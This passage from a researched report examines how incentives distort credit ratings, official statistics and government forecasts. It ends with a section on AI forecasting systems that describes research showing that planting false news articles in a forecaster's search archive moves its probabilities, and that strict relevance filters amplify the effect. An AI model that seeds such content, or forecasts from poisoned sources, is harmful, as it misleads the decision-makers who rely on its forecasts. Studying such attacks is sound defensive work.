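| What the CDO contained | Average upward adjustment to the AAA share | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage-backed securities | 8.1 points | 79% |
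| Other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63% |
| Corporate loans | 16.0 points | 30% |
| Bonds | 10.4 points | 24% |

Generous adjustments do not seem to have been the main cause of the collapse. CDOs made of corporate loans had the largest adjustments, but mortgage CDOs, which had the smallest, were downgraded most. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which had built and sold such products, each wrote off more than $25 billion on them, which suggests that the false confidence was widely shared.

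The agencies' mistakes matched financial incentives, which is hard to explain as honest error. A wrong assumption about house prices gives an agency no reason to adjust a rating because a competitor is more lenient, to apply different standards to new and old deals, or to spare a company a downgrade because it would raise the company's interest costs. The most reasonable conclusion is that shared errors about housing caused most of the collapse and that capture also made ratings more generous.

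The two causes also reinforced each other. CDO designers had free access to the agencies' software, so they could find out how a deal would be rated before requesting a rating. A designer who tried many combinations of debts would tend to end up with those whose risk the model underestimated most. Even a model with no bias on average will be too optimistic about deals chosen this way. An agency that earned more with each extra deal had little incentive to look for this flaw.

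Corporate ratings stayed more accurate under the same payment model, partly because companies publish detailed accounts, so agencies can rate a bond without the issuer's cooperation. A CDO's designer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. Agencies also had many corporate clients, while a few banks controlled most of the structured business. Twelve banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample that Bolton and colleagues cite. An agency that offended a large bank could lose many deals, rather than the single fee it would lose with a corporate client.

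### Reforms after the crisis

*Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) divides reformers into those who blamed the issuer-pays model and those who blamed the rules that gave ratings official force. Coffee sided with the first group, but the US Congress did more of what the second group wanted.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. Bank regulators asked for suggestions that August in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines of the Federal Banking Agencies* (2010), and by 2013 they had replaced ratings in their capital rules with formulas and other measures. This reduced the regulatory value of a high rating, but many private investment mandates and loan contracts still depend on ratings.

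Congress also tried to make the agencies easier to sue by removing an exemption that had protected them from liability as experts when their ratings appeared in a bond's official sales documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include the ratings. Rules for some asset-backed securities required ratings in those documents, so sales of these securities stalled within days, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that it would not enforce the requirement.

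The threat of punishment seems to have changed agencies' behaviour, though not in the intended way. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the Act passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades contained less information. An agency that fears being blamed for optimism can protect itself by being too pessimistic, but this does not make its ratings more accurate.

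*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate government debt ratings to gain market share.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its ratings of mortgage products, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both agencies also made promises about the quality of future ratings. Herpfer and Maturana nevertheless found no weakening in the link between the cost of a downgrade and the agencies' reluctance to make one. The settlements concerned a different product and came years after the ratings, so an analyst deciding whether to spare a corporate client a downgrade may not have expected a similar penalty.

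Changing who pays has proved harder. In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge up front for rating certain mortgage securities, whatever grade they gave. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront fees remove agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but borrowers can still shop around for the best one. Preventing this would require agencies to disclose every rating a borrower requested. An agency paid up front may also work less carefully, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators supervise its methods.

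A more ambitious idea is to have someone other than the borrower choose the agency. Mathis and colleagues proposed that a trading platform collect the fee from the borrower and pay the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate structured products, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its report in 2012 and never set up such a system, so nobody knows how well assignment would work for credit ratings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, however, random assignment made environmental auditors more truthful.

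### Private ratings for insurers

In the United States, capital rules for banks no longer depend on credit ratings, but the rules for insurers often do. Life insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans that investors make directly instead of buying publicly traded bonds. To calculate how much capital it needs, an insurer can use a private rating, which only the borrower, the investors and the regulators may see. A higher rating means the insurer needs less capital, so it has the same interest in a generous rating that banks had before 2008.

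Private ratings also lack some of the protections that helped corporate ratings. There is often no public market price to compare them with, and other agencies can't easily publish their own opinion without access to the borrower's accounts. Much of the business has gone to smaller agencies, for which one regular client may matter a great deal.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate their rules, compared about a hundred private ratings with assessments by its own analysts and found that the private ratings were between two and three notches higher on average. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, and it may exaggerate the typical gap if insurers were most likely to seek a private rating when they expected the NAIC's analysts to be strict. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves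 the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies' commercial incentives could lead them to inflate ratings of private credit held by insurers.

Since January 2026, the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own view by three notches or more. This adds an opinion from someone neither the borrower nor the insurer chose. But it also creates a new cutoff, because a rating that is two notches too high can go unchallenged.

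## What happens to official figures when money or office depends on them?

A borrower who dislikes a credit rating can ask another agency, but a government often has more direct options when it dislikes an official figure, because it appoints the people who produce the figure, pays them and writes their rules. It can change how they measure the past or what they forecast, or punish them for unwelcome numbers.

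### Greek deficits and the 3% limit

EU rules limit each government's yearly deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. A country has to meet this limit to join the euro, and members that exceed it can face closer supervision and fines. Governments calculate their own deficits and report them twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which checks and publishes them.

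Greece's figures repeatedly turned out far too low. The numbers below come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), except for the final 2009 figure, which the news agency MNI reported in November 2010.

| Year | Earlier figure for the deficit (% of GDP) | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 (March 2004) | 4.1 (September 2004) |
| 2001 | 1.4 (March 2004) | 3.7 (September 2004) |
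| 2002 | 1.4 (March 2004) | 3.7 (September 2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7 (March 2004) | 4.6 (September 2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0 (April 2009) | 7.7 (October 2009) |
| 2009 | 3.7 (forecast, spring 2009) | 15.4 (November 2010) |

In March 2004 Greece reported deficits below the 3% limit for all four years from 2000 to 2003. Six months later, the revised figures for all four years were above it. For 2000 to 2002, the largest correction was for omitted military spending. Greece reported its 2006 deficit six times between April 2007 and October 2009, always at between 2.5% and 2.9%. In November 2010 Eurostat revised it to 5.7%.

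Some of the change for 2009 was real, since the economy was shrinking and the government had overspent in an election year. Poor record-keeping also played a part. The Commission found that officials sometimes passed on figures by phone, with no written record. But it concluded that the Greek authorities had also deliberately misreported figures in 2009, and that the statistical service was not independent of the finance ministry.

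The main objection is that the people who revised the figures also had a stake in them. Both big revisions, in 2004 and 2009, followed a change of government, and a new government gains by making its predecessor's deficit look large. In 2009 Greece sent Eurostat two different sets of figures, on 2 and 21 October, with an election in between. Politicians from the party that lost power in 2004 complained that the new government had changed the rule for when to count weapons purchases, which moved spending into their years in office. The rule change could explain part of the 2004 revision, but not why Eurostat, which had no such stake, kept finding errors in the same direction under governments of both parties.

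Other countries besides Greece also responded to the limit. A deficit normally adds the same amount to a government's debt, so if debt rises by much more than the reported deficits, some spending may have gone unreported. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, found that the EU's deficit rules led governments to use such gaps to hide deficits, especially in recessions, when cutting the real deficit hurts most. A gap can also have innocent causes, such as buying shares or a fall in the currency. But the rules made the deficit figure matter more without changing who calculated it, so the finding is good evidence that relying on a figure leads people to manipulate it.

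### Argentina's price index

The Argentine government stood to save a lot of money by reporting low inflation in the 2000s, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) describes how the government tried to identify the shops in the price survey and intervened in the statistical office.

In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo checked official inflation figures against prices on the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, collected between October 2007 and March 2011. In Argentina, average annual inflation from 2007 to 2011 was 8.5% according to the official index and 20.1% according to the online index. Over four years, prices would rise by 39% at the official rate and by 108% at the online rate.

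One supermarket's website leaves out rent and most services, and its prices may be unusual. Cavallo addresses this concern with results from the other four countries, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the online indexes came close to official inflation in both level and timing. The method therefore seems sound enough to detect an error of more than ten percentage points, although it can't give Argentina's true rate to the nearest percentage point.

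Argentina had also issued securities that paid out if the economy grew fast enough. For 2013 the threshold was about 3.2%. Earlier official estimates had pointed to growth of 4.9%, but in 2014 the government switched to a new method and reported 3.0%, so it paid nothing. In 2023 an English court ordered it to pay investors about €1.3 billion. The judge was interpreting a contract and did not need to decide whether anyone had falsified the data. But people had suspected the government of exaggerating growth for years, and now it had reported a figure just below the threshold for payment.

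Governments can also influence a figure by leaving an outdated method in place. In February 2026 the head of Argentina's statistical office, Marco Lavagna, resigned after the government postponed a new price index. The existing index is based on what households bought in 2004, and the new one would use a survey from 2017 and 2018. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said the change would wait until inflation was under control and that it made "virtually no difference", according to MercoPress (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that economists thought the old formula understated price rises.

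The weights matter when some prices rise much faster than others. If services rise by 4% in a month and goods by 2%, raising the weight on services from a third to a half increases measured inflation from 2.7% to 3.0%. The Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026) reports that Caputo denied any interference. Nobody has shown that the government falsified the index this time, but it did make updating the index depend on falling inflation, the result it wanted.

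### Growth in China and in autocracies

Chinese local officials have long had better career prospects if their area's economy grows quickly, and their own governments supply much of the growth data. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, compared those data with value-added tax receipts. Officials can invent factory output fairly easily, but to report false tax receipts they would have to find the money.

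The national statistical office knew about the problem and had been reducing the local figures by about 5% of GDP on average since the mid-2000s. Judging by the tax data, this was roughly enough until 2008. After that, local exaggeration grew and the correction did not keep up. The four economists estimated that official figures overstated national growth by a little under two percentage points a year in the years up to 2016.

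Tax receipts can also change because officials collect taxes more strictly or the tax covers more businesses, and China was extending value-added tax to services during this period. *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) reaches a different conclusion, using satellite images of lights at night to decide how much weight to give various economic indicators. The size of the national error is therefore uncertain.

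The evidence of local manipulation is stronger. The governor of Liaoning province admitted in 2017 that local governments there had faked their accounts for years, and in 2018 a large development zone in Tianjin cut its reported GDP for 2016 by a third. *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that local growth figures were just above the official target much more often than just below it.

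Martínez (2022) applied the night-lights method to the whole world in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* For the same increase in brightness, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so a country that grew by 4% might report 5.4%.

Light and income may be related differently in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation, such as more mining or heavy industry, but the gap remained after Martínez allowed for many such differences. Two further results are harder to explain without manipulation. The gap was concentrated in investment and government spending, for which statisticians depend heavily on information from the government. It also appeared mainly after countries had become too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Before that, a government that exaggerated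 its growth risked losing aid. These results are averages across many countries, so they don't show whether any particular country manipulated its figures.

### The World Bank's business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised good positions to investors, and some made a higher rank an official goal. The governments being ranked were also the Bank's shareholders and clients, which made the Bank vulnerable to capture in much the same way as a rating agency.

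In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported to the World Bank's board that a draft of the Bank's Doing Business 2018 report had ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. After pressure from senior management, staff changed some of the inputs, which raised China's score by less than one point. That was enough to return China to 78th because many countries had similar scores.

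For the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved countries. Investigators linked the change to Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank, partly as a paying client for its advice.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, denied pressing staff to manipulate the figures. By 2021 she headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose board reviewed the report and decided that it did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The disagreement was mainly about who was responsible, as an audit by the Bank had already concluded that China should have been 85th. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

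### Budget forecasts

Governments can also make their forecast for next year look better, since nobody can check it yet. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications*, examined official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, they overstated the budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

That pattern doesn't prove dishonesty. The errors were larger in booms, when many people expect good times to last, and a finance ministry can sincerely believe that its own policies will work.

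A cutoff gives a better test, because ordinary optimism would not depend on a 3% deficit limit. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that euro governments were especially over-optimistic when their current deficit was above 3%, repeatedly predicting rapid improvements that did not happen. Their later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016), compares government forecasts with private ones. Between 1999 and 2007, euro governments avoided forecasting deficits above 3%, even when such deficits were on the way. Private forecasters, who had much of the same economic news but faced no penalty for predicting a breach, did not avoid such forecasts.

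A government's forecast is partly a promise, so some of its bias may be innocent. A finance minister whose deficit is 4% may intend to cut it to 2.9% and then lose the vote in parliament. Private forecasters would be right to doubt the plan, but the minister would not have been lying. This explanation becomes less convincing each time the same government fails to keep the same promise. The bias at the limit therefore looks mostly deliberate, or at least like optimism that nobody in the ministry had a reason to correct. The smaller bias found everywhere could easily be honest.

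### Forecasts of passengers and traffic

As with the flood barrier in the earlier example, a high enough forecast for a transport project can release a large amount of public money. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual use for 210 projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and actual passenger numbers were about half the forecast on average. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but in both directions, and actual traffic averaged about 10% more than forecast. The forecasts had not improved in 30 years.

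Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspected that much of the bias in rail forecasts was deliberate, because honest forecasters should learn from decades of mistakes. Natural optimism among planners should also have made road forecasts too high. Rail promoters had a stronger reason to exaggerate because they often had to compete for central government grants.

But a large average error can arise even if every forecast is honest. Suppose every proposed railway would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and forecasters typically miss by 4,000 in either direction. The government builds only those with a forecast above 12,000. The average forecast for the lines it builds will be about 14,600, so their actual use will fall 31% short. Railways whose forecasts were too low don't get built, so their errors don't offset the overestimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) make this argument in *Cost overruns and demand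 shortfalls – Deception or selection?* The argument also explains why experience doesn't reduce the average error, because the government keeps choosing projects whose forecasts are too high.

Selection should affect roads too, unless officials pay less attention to traffic forecasts when deciding which roads to build. The American planner Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on such forecasts, and many said they had to revise their numbers repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. Some rail forecasters clearly distorted their figures. We can't tell how many did so from the average shortfall, because it combines their exaggerations with the effect of selection.

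### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

After the Greek figures were discredited, parliament created an independent statistical authority called ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF, became its head in August 2010. That November, ELSTAT reported the deficit of 15.4% for 2009. The Eurogroup (2010), made up of the euro countries' finance ministers, noted that Eurostat had validated the new data.

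A criminal investigation began in September 2011 and led to charges in 2013. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece's former statistics chief is disturbing* describes two main accusations. Prosecutors said Georgiou had inflated the deficit, which supposedly forced Greece into a bailout and cost it €171 billion. They also said he had broken the law by sending the figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them.

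Two former board members supported the claim about the deficit, according to in.gr (2018), but the case file contained Eurostat's approval of the calculation. The dates also count against the accusation. The official deficit estimate was already 13.6% when Greece agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. Later Greek governments used the revised figures to negotiate their loans.

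The charge about the board vote lasted longer. A court acquitted Georgiou in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, according to Amstat News (2023). In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial had been unfair. Greece's Supreme Court later reopened the case, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). The court annulled the conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

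Georgiou's eventual victory offers other statisticians little reassurance. The figures stood, but Georgiou faced 15 years of legal trouble for producing them, and nobody prosecuted the officials behind the earlier figures as persistently. If statisticians can be tried for unwelcome numbers but seldom are for flattering ones, a cautious statistician will prefer flattering numbers even if no minister asks for them.

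### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also removed 258,000 jobs from its estimates for May and June, as Legis1 notes. Within hours President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the numbers rigged. The administration offered no evidence. Large revisions are normal in this survey because many employers reply late.

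McEntarfer would have found it hard to rig the figures. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the commissioner has no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before publication. The same agency produces the US cost-of-living index, so this separation may help to explain why Campbell, despite his own law, thought the index had escaped distortion.

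The dismissal could still do harm if people stopped trusting the data. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) compared a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after the dismissal and found that it rose. Using earlier research on uncertainty, they estimated that the increase corresponded to about $20 billion of lost output. They also estimated that public trust in the statistics brings about $25 in benefits for each $1 of the agency's budget.

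That estimate is very uncertain. Trump also ordered new tariffs on dozens of countries on 31 July, and the jobs report was itself bad news, so a comparison of two weeks can't easily isolate the effect of the firing. The $20 billion is also inferred from the average effects of uncertainty rather than from an observed loss of output.

Trump first nominated EJ Antoni to replace McEntarfer, but the White House withdrew the nomination because Antoni lacked the votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Pulls Antoni's Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025). The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the agency, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Matsumoto took office four days later.

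Choosing a career economist to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes it less likely that the White House can dictate the numbers. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, the economist Heidi Shierholz argues that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, and that lost trust and reduced resources may do more damage in the long run. A smaller survey is less precise even if everyone involved is honest, and its larger revisions give politicians more chances to claim that someone rigged it.

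### The CIA's retracted reports

Intelligence assessments are harder to check than job figures because the evidence is secret and the conclusions are often matters of judgement. On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 assessments to be retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said they had fallen short of professional standards and had not been independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by the agency's deputy director agreed.

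The CIA released censored versions of three of the reports. They covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. The last dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term.

Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, sees the retractions as political interference. Former officials who looked at the three reports reportedly found no sign of bias or poor work, and thought the reports reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. Stabile argues that the report on extremist recruitment has proved accurate, citing a woman whom a US court sentenced in 2025 to 30 years in prison for her part in an online terrorist group. The advisory board includes political allies of the president.

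Stabile's evidence doesn't fully rebut the CIA's complaint, because a report's conclusions can be accurate even if politics influenced its choice of topic. But the CIA announced its judgment without identifying a false statement or faulty inference in any of the three reports, and choosing topics that interest the current government is a large part of an intelligence agency's job. The published evidence therefore supports the critics more than the CIA on these three, though outsiders can't judge the other 16.

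Analysts had another reason to be careful. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the National Intelligence Council's two most senior officials. Stabile notes that one of the council's assessments had reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang.

### Inspecting the accounts

Eurostat visited Greece ten times between 2004 and 2009 and publicly questioned its figures five times, but missed much of the misreporting. According to the Commission's 2010 report, this was because the law relied on governments to report in good faith and Eurostat had no power to audit the ministries and hospitals that supplied the raw data. The Commission had asked for something close to audit powers in 2005, but the member states agreed to less.

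In July 2010 EU governments gave Eurostat wider access to government accounts. According to the European Commission (2011), Greece sent a further set of figures that November after a Eurostat visit. Eurostat accepted the Greek data without reservation in the following years. Since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misreporting. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 over health spending in Valencia, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the accounts of the state of Salzburg.

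Greek statistics improved, and audit powers probably helped, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other changes at the time. Greece also had a new statistical authority with a determined head, and lenders were inspecting its finances as a condition of the bailout. The Commission had warned that stronger powers could reduce the risk of false reporting but not remove it.

### Independent budget forecasts

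An independent fiscal council is a public body that produces or checks budget forecasts without taking orders from the finance ministry. Frankel and Schreger found that the extra optimism of governments above the 3% limit was smaller in countries where an independent institution made its own forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, also found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. But Beetsma and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and governments that want honest forecasts may also be the most willing to set up a council.

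Chile uses panels of independent experts more narrowly, to estimate two numbers its budget rule depends on: the long-run price of copper and the economy's normal rate of growth. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts, unlike those of most countries, had not been too optimistic.

A fiscal council needs protection from the government it checks. Hungary's council criticised the government's budget plans in 2010, and parliament soon removed the funding for its staff and replaced it with a much weaker arrangement.

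### Keeping ministers away from the numbers

Officials who see a figure early can prepare a misleading explanation, trade on it, or press statisticians to reconsider. An hour before the US jobs figures came out in June 2018, Trump, who had already seen them, wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to them, and bond markets moved.

Britain provides the best test of a ban on early access to official statistics. Ministers and officials could see many figures up to 24 hours before release until July 2017, when the Office for National Statistics ended the practice. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone!*, found that the pound had tended to move in the direction of the coming news before important releases, and that this largely stopped after the ban. This is good evidence of fewer leaks. We don't know whether the ban also made the figures more honest, although a minister who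 hasn't seen a number has little chance to get it changed.

Statistical offices can leak data without a politician being involved. The Labor Department's inspector general found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024 and still needed better safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*).

### Checking against outside data

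Supermarket prices, tax receipts and satellite images exposed problems in official figures that official checks had missed or failed to correct. Their advantage was that the people with a stake in the official figures didn't control them. They could lose that advantage if governments started to rely on them. For example, a country whose aid depended on how little light satellites detected at night would have a reason to switch off its street lights.

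Exposure also doesn't force a government to stop. Cavallo's online prices covered Argentina from 2007, and the IMF reprimanded the country in 2013 for its inaccurate data, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026). The government introduced a new index in 2014, but a credible one came only after a different president took office in December 2015. Until then, investors and unions could at least use other estimates, though the government tried to prevent this. In 2011 it fined private economists for publishing their own inflation figures, so opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine for speaking, began announcing the economists' average each month.

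## Can outsiders move an AI forecast by changing what it reads?

Supermarket prices and satellite images helped expose false official figures because governments did not control those sources. AI forecasters also rely on outside information, but much of it comes from the open web, where anyone with a stake in the forecast can publish. The contractor who wants the flood forecast to rise from 27% to 31% might be able to raise it by publishing a convincing false article about the river, without bribing a technician or betting on a market.

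Writing that article is only worthwhile if people act on AI forecasts, which depends on how good the forecasts are and who uses them.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary yes-or-no questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

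Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by the autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the test's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% every time would score 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose AI models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with old human forecasts. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that there were 39 of them and that they forecast only once. Because the AI systems answered different questions, the institute has to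 adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

A competition on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment's article cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but that lead has almost disappeared. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

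AI forecasters are less proven on questions about what a policy would change. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions that began with "if", and that experts still think superforecasters are better at such questions. A ministry might therefore get a good forecast of the chance of a flood but a poorer one of how much damage a barrier would prevent.

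### Who uses them?

There is little public evidence that governments act on AI forecasts. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved. Neither article says that the report contained a forecast or influenced a decision. Ellis also described plans for AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft their key judgments and, within a decade, for officers to manage teams of AI agents.

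Financial firms have a more immediate use for good forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The paper shows that Bridgewater invested in the technology, but not that it trades on the system's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) repeats two stronger claims from founders of forecasting companies. One said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the other said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believes them, but both claims are the founders' own accounts.

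The same article predicts that companies will consult AI forecasters before they launch products and that defence analysts will quote them in presentations. Low prices make that plausible. One system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the number of colds in the United States by 2040. It cited 212 sources, far more than a busy official would check.

### How an AI forecast comes together

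Designs differ, but most AI forecasters follow roughly the steps below.

| Step | What the system does | What an outsider might influence |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Writes search terms and collects documents | Which documents are there to find |
| Filter | Rates each document's relevance and keeps the best | How relevant a false document looks |
| Summary | Reduces each document to its main points | The claims that reach the forecast |
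| Forecast | Produces several probabilities, since answers vary from run to run | The evidence behind all of them |
| Combination | Takes an average or median, or has another model reconcile them | The result, if false evidence reaches enough of the forecasts |

An outsider who can guess what the official will ask doesn't need access to the model, its instructions or the question itself. Guessing is easy if a ministry has announced that it will decide about a barrier.

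In Bridgewater's system, several AI agents search independently, then a supervisor looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. Alur and colleagues first tried having a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, but this was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight. A manipulator who had misled only one agent could exploit that weakness. The supervisor's extra searches could expose the false claim, unless they returned the same false article.

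Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the last step in Bridgewater's system moves them towards 0% or 100%. This correction can increase a manipulator's effect on the forecast. Suppose it squares the odds. An uncorrected flood forecast of 38% then becomes 27%, while one of 40% becomes 31%. The contractor could move the final forecast across the ministry's 30% cutoff by changing the uncorrected one by only two points.

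### The effect of one false article

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how far false news could move an AI forecast. They took 500 prediction-site questions whose answers were already known, and built an archive of 17.4 million real news articles. For each question, the AI could read only articles collected before the forecast date. They then had a language model write false news reports that supported a chosen answer, and added these to their own copy of the archive, publishing nothing on the web.

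One false article per question raised the average forecast by 13 percentage points. It also pushed 56% of the forecasts that had started below 50% above that level. Five articles pushed 74% of them above it, and ten pushed 89%. For example, the system first gave a 15% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, when the market price implied 1%. Lu and Zhang then added five false reports about a government directive. Four passed the system's filter, and its forecast rose to 85%.

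Lu and Zhang ran two checks to see whether the forecasts could have changed for other reasons. When they ran the same system again, 12% of forecasts crossed 50% by chance. When they added five balanced articles on the topic, 30% of the forecasts that had started below 50% rose above it. These small models tended to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. The share of forecasts that crossed 50% was therefore about 44 percentage points higher with five slanted articles than with five balanced ones.

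The 56% figure for a single article does not include a similar adjustment. The false content would account for about 44 of those percentage points if one neutral article had no effect beyond chance, and 26 if it had as much effect as five neutral articles. Either would be a large effect for about 400 words of text.

The average forecast rose by between 21 and 22 points whether the false articles carried the name of a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the most common outlets in the archive. A person would probably be more suspicious of a dramatic report that appeared only on an unknown site.

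Lu and Zhang used five articles to push each forecast toward the other side of 50%, and accuracy fell sharply. Their more cautious forecaster's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

However, these systems were poor forecasters to begin with. Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 15% to every question would have scored about 0.13 (lower is better), and market prices scored 0.07. One of the models scored 0.25 with its standard news search, which is too inaccurate for a ministry to rely on, and did better with no news at all (0.16).

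The standard forecaster predicted "yes" too often, so false articles that pushed its answers towards "no" improved its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement even though someone was manipulating every forecast. The railway's backers, who want a lower flood forecast, could benefit from this kind of attack.

### Why stricter filtering made things worse

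Lu and Zhang instructed their cautious forecaster to distrust speculative reports and keep only the most relevant documents. These instructions made it more accurate on genuine news but easier to manipulate. Five false articles raised its average forecast by 22 points and the standard version's by 18, after subtracting the effect of neutral articles.

The relevance filter removed more genuine articles than false ones. The false articles averaged 5.8 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 6, and the genuine ones averaged 3.4. Someone had written the false articles for that very question, while a genuine report on rainfall may mention the river only in its eighth paragraph. The standard forecaster kept up to ten documents, of which about four were false. The cautious one kept up to five, of which nearly four were false, so false reports made up about three quarters of its evidence, compared with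 two fifths of the standard forecaster's.

The two versions also had different instructions, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the change came from the filter. But the problem would apply to any filter that rewards relevance and can't test whether a document is true. A search for the most useful article on a narrow question will favour an article that someone wrote to answer it.

### Three defences

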